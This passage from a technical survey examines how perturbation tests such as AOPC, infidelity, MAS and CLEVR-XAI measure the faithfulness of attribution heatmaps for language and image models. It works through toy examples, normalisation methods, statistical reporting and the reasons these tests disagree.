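The best MoRF order scores 1 and the best LeRF order scores 0. (The equation printed in Edin and colleagues' paper subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would put every score between −1 and 0, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the lower limit, as above.) An AOPC of 0.60 becomes 0.40 in the linear model with spread weights, 0.45 in the linear model with concentrated weights and 1 in the OR model.

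The exact version tries every order in which the features can be removed. Four features have 24 orders, but 12 have 479,001,600. If the fill is fixed, 12 features need only 4,096 runs of the model, because the output depends on which features are missing, not the order in which they were removed. A text of 100 words would still need too many runs, so Edin and colleagues also offer an approximation that uses beam search, inspired by Zhou and Shah's search for the best ranking. At each step, it keeps only the B partial orders with the largest total drops, where B is the beam size. The upper limit is the largest final total divided by the number of features, N. A second search keeps the smallest totals and gives the lower limit.

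The paper chooses the beam size B by starting at 1 and doubling it until two doublings in a row hardly change the limits. A small beam can miss features that matter only in combination. In the OR model, every first removal leaves the output at 1, so a search with B = 1 picks the first feature arbitrarily. If it starts with feature 3, it then removes feature 4 for a drop of 0.3 and ends with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. A heatmap with the right order would then get a normalised score above 1.

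The search takes about B · N² runs of the model. With B = 5 and BERT running on an A100 GPU, it took about a minute for a text of 100 words and about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. Researchers can reuse the limits for every attribution method they test on the same model and text. With the same beam size, a photograph divided into 25 patches needs about 3,100 runs. Treating its 50,176 pixels individually would take more than 12 billion, so normalised AOPC is practical for images only when they are divided into large regions.

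#### What normalising changed

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2. The texts came from five datasets: Yelp, IMDB and SST-2 for review sentiment, AG-News for news topics, and SNLI for whether one sentence follows from another. They used eight attribution methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and occlusion, and ranked both the models and the methods before and after normalising.

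The table gives the Kendall correlation between the two rankings. This is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. Comprehensiveness here is the AOPC in MoRF order, and sufficiency is the AOPC in LeRF order.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
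| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A correlation of 0.47 means that about 27% of the pairs of models swapped places, while the methods mostly kept their order. Edin and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent across all the datasets, but the ranking of the models did not change at all for sufficiency on SNLI.

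The ranking of methods is stable because, for one model and one text, normalising subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same number, which cannot change their order. The order can change only when scores are averaged over several texts. Suppose method A leads method B by 0.10 on a text whose limits are 0.50 apart, and trails by 0.06 on a text whose limits are 0.10 apart. A's average lead on the raw scores is 0.02. After normalising, the differences are 0.20 and −0.60, so B leads by an average of 0.20. Normalising gives extra weight to inputs where the removal order hardly affects the output, so a researcher who compares methods on a single model is probably better off with the raw scores.

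AG-News was also the hardest dataset to normalise. It needed a beam size of 1,000, while the others needed only 5, even though its texts are shorter than Yelp's. Edin and colleagues suspect that these models rely on combinations of words, as the OR model does, but they did not test this.

A normalised score still needs a random baseline, because chance is not always at 0.5. In the toy examples, the average order gets 0.50 in both linear models, 0.33 in the OR model and 0.67 in the AND model. One ranking may also be unable to reach both limits. In the OR model, the best MoRF order removes features 1 and 2 first, but reversing it gives an AOPC of 0.40, above the lower limit of 0.325. The search also runs the model on damaged inputs, so the upper limit may come from an order that scores highly because of the damage, and a heatmap can fall short of such a limit and still be faithful.

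### Cheaper reference points

Several corrections need far fewer runs of the model. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) normalises scores by dividing by the difference between the model's output for the full text and its output for an empty one, which takes one extra run. This matters when a model has a strong default answer. The paper's example is a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and predicts "no attack" for an empty text. An empty rationale then seems perfectly sufficient for every "no attack" prediction, and normalising shows that it is uninformative.

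For images, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, rescale each average curve by its own highest and lowest values before computing the area, because they compare networks whose probabilities are not calibrated alike. This rescaling would make the two curves at the start of this section identical. Neither correction would change anything in the toy models, whose outputs all run from 1 to 0. Both corrections adjust for the height of a curve, while the toy models differ in how they spread and combine their evidence.

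A random baseline only partly corrects for that. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each score by the baseline's score, so values above 1 are better than chance. After this division, the best possible orders in the toy models score 1.20 with spread weights, 1.44 with concentrated weights, 1.44 for OR and 1.11 for AND. Dividing by the baseline is a good way to check that a heatmap beats chance, but it doesn't put the models on a common scale.

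#### Comparing a heatmap with its own reverse

A single random order is also a noisy reference. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) proposes comparing a heatmap's ranking with its reverse. The quality gap estimate (QGE) is the heatmap's score minus the score of the reversed ranking, so it takes two tests and no random draws. A gap near zero means the ranking is about as good as its reverse. The paper scores a heatmap by the model's average output while only the heatmap's top features remain, and with that score the QGE equals the symmetric relevance gain.

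They first checked the idea on two tabular datasets, Avila (10 features) and Glass (9 features), which were small enough to test every possible feature ranking. For five inputs from each, they measured how well the gap preserved the order of the original scores. The Kendall correlation was 0.70 on Avila and 0.74 on Glass. A random baseline matched this only when averaged over more than six random rankings.

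On ImageNet, they sampled 10,000 random rankings for each of 25 images and tested five networks. The gap improved the correlation over a single random baseline by 0.108 to 0.150 with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, but by only 0.016 to 0.040 with single pixels, so the method is most useful with large regions. In a separate check with a ResNet-18, Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested whether scores stay steady under small disturbances and change under disruptive ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, pixel-flipping scored 0.849 with the reversed ranking and 0.634 with the random one.

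The ranking comparison makes the random baseline look worse than it needs to be. Subtracting the same number from all the scores for an image doesn't change their order, so a random baseline shared by every heatmap would have given a correlation of exactly 1. The lower figures imply that each heatmap got its own random draw. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) avoids this noise by generating one random heatmap per image and comparing every method with it.

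A reversed ranking is also not always the worst one. In the AND model, removing features in the order 1, 3, 4, 2 gives the highest possible AOPC, 0.925, and so does the reverse order, 2, 4, 3, 1. The gap between them is zero, which correctly shows that feature 2 should not be last but does not measure how good the top of the ranking is. The gap also depends on the model's limits. For the correct rankings in the linear models, it is 0.25 with spread weights and 0.55 with concentrated ones, so it suits comparisons within one model.

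### Reporting a comparison

A paper should plot the whole MoRF and LeRF curves next to the random curve and state how it computed the score. The random curve is essential even when removing pixels in the order given by each heatmap lowers the output. *endoExplain* (Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, 2026) removed the top 20% of pixels from 1,000 colonoscopy images according to five attribution methods and recorded the change in the logit for "polyp". As a control, it removed the same number of pixels at random, 20 times per image. The random removals also lowered the logit, so a drop alone does not show that a heatmap found the evidence.

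The average score should be reported with its spread over images. One easily understood figure is the share of images on which one method beats another. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* compares DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference image back through the network, with DeepSHAP, which takes more computation because it averages over several reference images. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP won on 60% to 80% of the images by most measures. On MNIST, DeepLIFT won on a majority of the images, so the extra computation would not have been worthwhile there.

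Researchers should compare methods image by image, because some images' scores drop easily whichever pixels are removed. The same paper uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and tests whether those favouring one method outweigh those favouring the other. Unlike a t-test, it doesn't require the differences to be normally distributed.

Pairing also reduces the number of images needed. Suppose each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the two methods' scores have a correlation of 0.6 across images. A 95% interval of ±0.02 around the difference then requires about 307 images if both methods are tested on the same images, or about 768 per method if they are tested on separate sets. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many images. The 256 images per dataset used in that paper are enough to detect moderate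 differences but not gaps of 0.01.

When a test uses few images, its result can depend on the fill. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, used 40 images to test whether gradient sensitivity beats random order. IROF, their version of region perturbation, removes segments of the image and divides each curve by its starting score. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the heatmaps were no better than chance) was 0.0000036 with a mean-coloured fill and 0.12 with a black one. They write that all the tests gave p-values below 0.05, but in their table the p-value for single-pixel removal with black is also above that, at 0.062.

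Researchers who test many methods need a stricter threshold. Fourteen methods form 91 pairs, and if none of them differed, a threshold of 0.05 would still flag four or five pairs on average. The Holm correction, which both Florez-Zela and the colonoscopy study use, tightens the threshold to allow for this. A pilot study can help settle the set-up beforehand. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* suggests running one on 64 images and keeping the measures that rank methods most consistently. Leaving those images out of the final comparison would be safest.

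Bootstrap intervals are a simple way to show uncertainty. The researcher draws a new sample from the tested images, with repeats allowed, recomputes the average, and does this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco warn that their intervals may be too narrow, because their dataset did not identify patients and several images may show the same patient. When patients are identified, it is better to sample patients, with all their images, rather than individual images.

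### Using AOPC to judge networks

Rieger and Hansen also compared five networks by their scores on 100 ImageNet photographs. Less accurate networks scored higher, so Rieger and Hansen inferred a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The first two columns of numbers below are their scores, on a scale where 100 would mean the output vanished at once. The third column is the difference between those two, and the last is that difference as a share of the distance from the random score to 100.

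| Network | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gain over random | Share of the distance to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 68.4 | 86.1 | 17.7 | 56% |
| ResNet-50 | 65.5 | 78.5 | 13.0 | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 16.8 | 43% |
| Inception | 60.3 | 78.7 | 18.4 | 46% |
| Xception | 50.1 | 73.5 | 23.4 | 47% |

VGG-19 has the highest raw score, but also the highest random score, so its output falls easily whichever pixels are removed. Xception has the lowest raw score but the largest gain over random. If the gain is instead measured as a share of the distance left above the random score, VGG-19 leads again. Because which model leads depends on how the scores are corrected for the random baseline, they are weak evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

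Samek and colleagues found a link on CIFAR-10 between a network's AOPC and its performance during training, but this link has a similar weakness. When Eiras-Franco and colleagues scored every possible ranking of the features on the Avila data, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.001 for an untrained network, 0.105 for a partly trained one and 0.191 for a fully trained one. Training spread the scores out, so a good heatmap could score higher later in training without ranking the features any better.

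Carton and colleagues gave several models the same human-marked rationales. On five of six datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, two much simpler models, even though RoBERTa was the most accurate. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading conferences that compare raw AOPC scores across models, and they argue that the conclusions drawn from these comparisons may need to be reconsidered.

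Matching images by their starting score removes one source of error. Florez-Zela sorted the pedestrian detections into five bins by starting score and compared the two datasets within each bin. In the three middle bins, the deletion area was still 0.034 to 0.048 higher on PIE than on JAAD, so starting scores alone did not explain the difference between the datasets. Dividing each curve by its starting score gave the same result in those bins but was unstable for weak detections, because a rise from 0.02 to 0.04, for example, counts as a 100% increase.

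A real difference between networks can also remain after AOPC is normalised. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX, an attribution method for transformers, reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT model trained on IMDB and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model trained on the same data. The other seven methods also did worse on the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that current attribution methods cannot describe. If so, the lower scores reflect how well these methods fit the network, and a better method might remove the difference. A comparable test for image classifiers would use the same photographs, fill and coarse patches for every network, and report each network's normalised scores and random baseline.

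## How the test agrees with other tests of faithfulness

A perturbation curve depends only on the order of a heatmap's scores. Suppose four regions contribute 7, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing a region subtracts its contribution. One heatmap has these correct scores, and another has the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both rank the regions in the same order, so for both the logit falls to 3, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the AOPC is 7. But a user would conclude from the correct heatmap that the top region supplied 70% of the evidence, and from the other that it supplied 40%.

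Other tests check the size of the relevance scores, and some of them don't alter the images. If the same heatmaps did best on these tests and on removal tests, that would be evidence that all the tests measure the same property.

### Tests that use the size of the scores

A simple test that uses the size of the scores is to remove each region by itself and correlate the drops in output with the scores. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used such a correlation to compare a network that produces its own relevance scores with methods such as LIME and LRP. In the example above, the correct heatmap gets a correlation of 1 and the other gets 0.85. The in-domain single deletion score from Hesse and colleagues would give both heatmaps 1, because it correlates ranks.

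Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to groups of features. A heatmap satisfies their property, sensitivity-n, if

Σ_{i in S} R_i = f(x) − f(x without S)

for every set S of n features, where R_i is the score of feature i. Occlusion of single features satisfies it for n = 1 by construction, and integrated gradients satisfies it when n covers all the features. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five methods they studied satisfies it for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

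For example, if a model outputs the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1, no pair of scores can meet the requirements for both n = 1 and n = 2. Removing either input alone doesn't change the output, so for n = 1 both scores must be 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so for n = 2 the scores must add up to 1.

Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how closely each method's scores match the effect of removing features. For each input, they drew 100 random feature sets of each size and correlated the sets' summed scores with the resulting drops in output. Occlusion did best for very small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. They recommend integrated gradients, LRP or DeepLIFT for the joint effects of many features.

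Their removal curves for a handwritten "0" fit this pattern. Removing pixels in occlusion's order lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order from integrated gradients had lowered it further. The two tests agree here, and sensitivity-n may explain why the curves cross.

#### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the error in the heatmap's predictions directly:

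infidelity = E_I [ (I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here I is a random change subtracted from the image x, and φ is the heatmap. The product I · φ multiplies each pixel's change by its score and adds up the results, which gives the drop that the heatmap predicts. The rest of the formula subtracts the actual drop, squares the error and averages over many changes, so a lower infidelity is better. If each region in the opening example has the value 1 and the test sets one region at a time to 0, the incorrect heatmap's errors are −3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, which gives an infidelity of 3.125, compared with 0 for the correct heatmap.

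Which method scores best depends largely on how the test changes the pixels. Yeh and colleagues prove that gradients are optimal when the test makes tiny changes to single pixels, occlusion when it sets single pixels to zero, and Shapley values when it changes a particular mix of pixel subsets. For occlusion and Shapley values, φ must first be multiplied by the pixel values. In general, the best heatmap is a least-squares fit to the drops the test measures, so a researcher can compute it from the test.

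Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity, where lower is better, by removing random squares from images. On ImageNet, their heatmap scored 0.04, compared with 0.15 for guided backpropagation, 0.24 for integrated gradients and 0.25 for gradient sensitivity. They had optimised their heatmap for this score, so its low result is unsurprising. The good result for guided backpropagation is more surprising, because Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps did not change when they randomised the network's weights. Infidelity also depends on the overall scale of the relevance scores, which may explain part of the gap between methods.

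#### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) describes Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which adjusts the ordinary insertion and deletion scores with an alignment penalty. At each step of an insertion test, MAS compares the model's output, rescaled to between 0 and 1, with the inserted pixels' share of the heatmap's total absolute relevance. The penalty is the average gap between the two. MAS subtracts it from the insertion score, and adds the matching penalty for deletion to the deletion score.

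The table shows the results of the tests on the opening example. The correlation and infidelity columns use single removals, and the last column gives the average gap over the five points of the deletion curve.

| Heatmap | Scores | AOPC | Correlation | Infidelity | Alignment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Too flat | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 0.85 | 3.125 | 0.10 |
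| Correct plus 2 | 9, 3.5, 3, 2.5 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.09 |
| Correct times 2 | 14, 3, 2, 1 | 7 | 1 | 13.125 | 0 |

Only infidelity penalises all three errors. Whether the last row should count as an error depends on how the scores are used. Doubling every score doesn't change the picture a user sees, but it matters to someone who reads the scores as amounts.

Walker and colleagues report that MAS is 4 times as sensitive to changes in a heatmap as existing scores, 2 times as consistent across images and 1.6 times as stable when the fill changes. Part of the gain in sensitivity comes from their choice of changes, because one adds a constant to every pixel of the heatmap, which cannot affect a score that uses only the order of the pixels. When they added random noise instead, the gain varied. For insertion with a ResNet-101, the score's relative change was 14.65 with MAS and 14.17 without it on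 ImageNet, but 11.60 and 1.51 on a dataset of aerial images.

MAS made rankings more consistent between images. On ImageNet with the same network, Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement that Tomsett and colleagues used, rose from 0.48 to 0.63 for insertion and from 0.38 to 0.68 for deletion. But a ranking can be consistent for the wrong reason. For a photograph of a warplane, a variant of integrated gradients scored higher than guided backpropagation under plain insertion (0.992 against 0.975). The penalty reversed the order (0.809 against 0.908) because the guided backpropagation map contained less noise. MAS also consistently favoured guided backpropagation across the ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test, so MAS may partly be rewarding heatmaps for looking clean.

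The penalty also makes sense only if the probability rises in proportion to the relevance inserted. Suppose two regions each add 5 to a logit that starts at 0, and the only other class has a logit of 0. Inserting one region raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.99, nearly its final value. A correct heatmap of the logit gives that region only half of the relevance, so MAS would penalise that heatmap.

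### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can test heatmaps without altering images if they already know which part of the image the model uses. Yeh and colleagues built a small test like this from pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model to rely on the animal and another to rely on the caption. Then they showed 16 people heatmaps from four methods and asked which half the model had used.

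People were right 88% of the time with the heatmap optimised for infidelity, 53% with integrated gradients, 50% with SmoothGrad and 47% with gradient sensitivity. The methods' infidelity scores follow the same order. However, each person saw only two heatmaps per method, so the last three results are about one answer apart. The optimised heatmap also had an advantage, because its perturbations were the two halves that people chose between.

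CLEVR-XAI, from Arras and colleagues, is much larger, with 10,000 computer-generated images that each show 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network receives an image and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each of the 39,761 simple questions singles out one object, so the researchers know where the relevance should be. A different question about the same image has a different correct heatmap, so a method cannot succeed by marking everything conspicuous.

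They scored the heatmaps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on the object. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scored pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels the object covers. The table gives the averages for questions that the network answered correctly.

| Attribution method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Rank accuracy, large objects |
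|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

#### Agreement with removal tests

The ranking only partly agrees with removal tests. LRP came first both here and in the 2015 comparison by Samek and colleagues. But deconvolution, which came second in 2015, ahead of gradient sensitivity, did much worse than it here. Grad-CAM came last in mass and rank accuracy, although it clearly beat random order in several removal tests. Its coarse heatmaps are probably one reason, since its rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55 for objects of more than 1,000 pixels.

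The conflict with ROAR is sharper. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than random order in the original ROAR experiments, but both do well here. Arras and colleagues suspect that ROAR's retraining departs too far from the original model and its task. They also suspect that artefacts affected the weight test, which guided backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed. They may be right, but the studies used different networks and tasks, so the conflict does not show which test is wrong.

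Each method's score also depends on its settings. Arras and colleagues chose the settings by their accuracy on this same benchmark, which a user with an ordinary photograph cannot do. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 in mass accuracy with a grey baseline but 0.27 with the usual black one, which would have ranked it below gradient times input.

#### Limits of synthetic tasks

CLEVR-XAI avoids the problem of unfamiliar images but relies on the assumption that a network that answers correctly has looked at the right object. Arras and colleagues checked this assumption with questions about colour, whose answers are visible only on the object. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 for these questions, close to the 0.85 for all simple questions. This is good evidence that the network mostly relied on the right object.

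The network may still use other parts of the image. Integrated gradients put 97% of its relevance on objects, including about 26% on objects that the question did not ask about. If the network compares objects to decide which one is "tiny", some of that relevance is correct, yet it lowers the score. The masks also leave out shadows, which can reveal an object's shape. For the 100,000 complex questions, which involve counting or comparing, the researchers had to define several masks because no single set of relevant objects is clearly right.

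The masks also can't show which pixels within the object mattered. A program that outlined the object named in the question would get a perfect score without using the network. And the plain grey background excludes the case where heatmaps are most useful, when a classifier relies on something unexpected, such as snow behind a husky. A good result on CLEVR-XAI makes a method more credible, but it doesn't replace testing the heatmaps of the model in use.

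### Why the tests disagree

Tests can disagree even about the settings of one method. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (Maeß, Montavon and colleagues, 2025) compared pixel-flipping with two scores that don't involve removing pixels. The first is entropy, which measures how widely the relevance is spread, and lower is better. The second compares an image's heatmaps for all classes, and is 1 if they are identical and higher if they differ. The researchers varied γ, a setting of LRP that favours positive contributions. A higher γ gives smoother heatmaps that differ less between classes.

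On ImageNet, the best γ was 0.04 by the class comparison and 0.3 by both pixel-flipping and entropy. On MNIST, it was 0.04 by the class comparison, 0.07 by pixel-flipping and 0.10 by entropy. Maeß and colleagues advise caution in drawing general conclusions from a single evaluation. Some disagreement among these tests is expected, because heatmaps can be sharp and differ between classes without being faithful, but disagreement among tests that are all meant to measure faithfulness is harder to explain.

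Shanklin and colleagues (2026) describe such tests as combinations of three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs the researcher compares with the original.
- **Assessment:** what counts as a good response from the model.
- **Aggregation:** how the researcher combines the results into one score.

AOPC's comparisons are the images along the removal curve, its assessment is the drop in output, and its aggregation is the mean. Comprehensiveness differs only in its comparisons, since it uses one altered input. Infidelity also takes a mean, but its assessment is the squared error of the heatmap's prediction. This scheme covers eight tests but not ROAR, which changes the model as well as the input.

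They also construct a model with four features for which a different heatmap scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model's output is 20 for the full input, and removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each heatmap's top two features. The last column adds the AOPC in MoRF order, calculated from the same model.

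| Heatmap | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | AOPC (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 13.2 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 11.6 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 12.2 |

AOPC prefers the same heatmap as infidelity, but it puts the other two in the opposite order.

#### An incomplete definition

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness is incomplete. It requires a heatmap to describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a heatmap does not specify what its scores mean. They could be predictions of how much the output will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the few features that suffice. Each reading calls for a different test, so a researcher has to justify the test by the explanation's purpose and the rules that apply to it.

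Their example is the notice US lenders must send to explain the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in predicted risk among factors such as credit history, and lists the factors with the largest shares.

The reference should suit the purpose of the notice, which is to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and to help the applicant see what fell short. Official guidance gives the example of comparing applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The bank's researchers allow such a reference but illustrate their method with a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile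 of every factor.

Deciding how to treat factors that act together is harder. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

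Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case, but it would fail when two factors are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Changing only one would not remove the penalty, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open. Their scheme makes the choice explicit, but the purpose of an explanation does not always determine it.

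#### Measurement error

The opposing view is that the tests are meant to measure the same property but disagree because they measure it badly, so better design should make them agree more. Arras and colleagues lean towards this view when they attribute conflicts with their results to artefacts, as do Walker and colleagues when they present MAS as a repair. Earlier results give this view some support. Noisy linear imputation with retraining brought the MoRF and LeRF rankings on CIFAR-10 closer together, and the symmetric relevance gain made rankings more consistent across set-ups.

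Shanklin and colleagues reply that the tests define different quantities, because their scheme reproduces each test's ranking exactly. This reply is incomplete because tests that follow different formulas can still be flawed measures of the same quantity, as two faulty thermometers are of temperature. For example, a grey fill and a noise fill can both be imperfect attempts to erase the same evidence. Shanklin and colleagues allow for this when they say that the choice of reference may be part of the definition in some settings and a source of error in others.

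The four-feature model is the stronger argument because the rankings reverse even though its outputs are exact and its altered inputs are not damaged photographs. The proof about sensitivity-n also supports this argument. No single list of scores can describe every joint effect in a nonlinear model, so better design cannot remove this kind of disagreement.

Both causes probably contribute to the low agreement that Tomsett and colleagues found between single-pixel correlations and removal curves. A researcher can partly separate them by changing one choice at a time. If two MoRF tests differ only in their fill and disagree, the fill is the likely cause, and a better fill may reduce the disagreement. If a MoRF test and infidelity disagree on the same altered images, the problem may be in the heatmap, which may rank the pixels correctly but give them relevance values of the wrong size.
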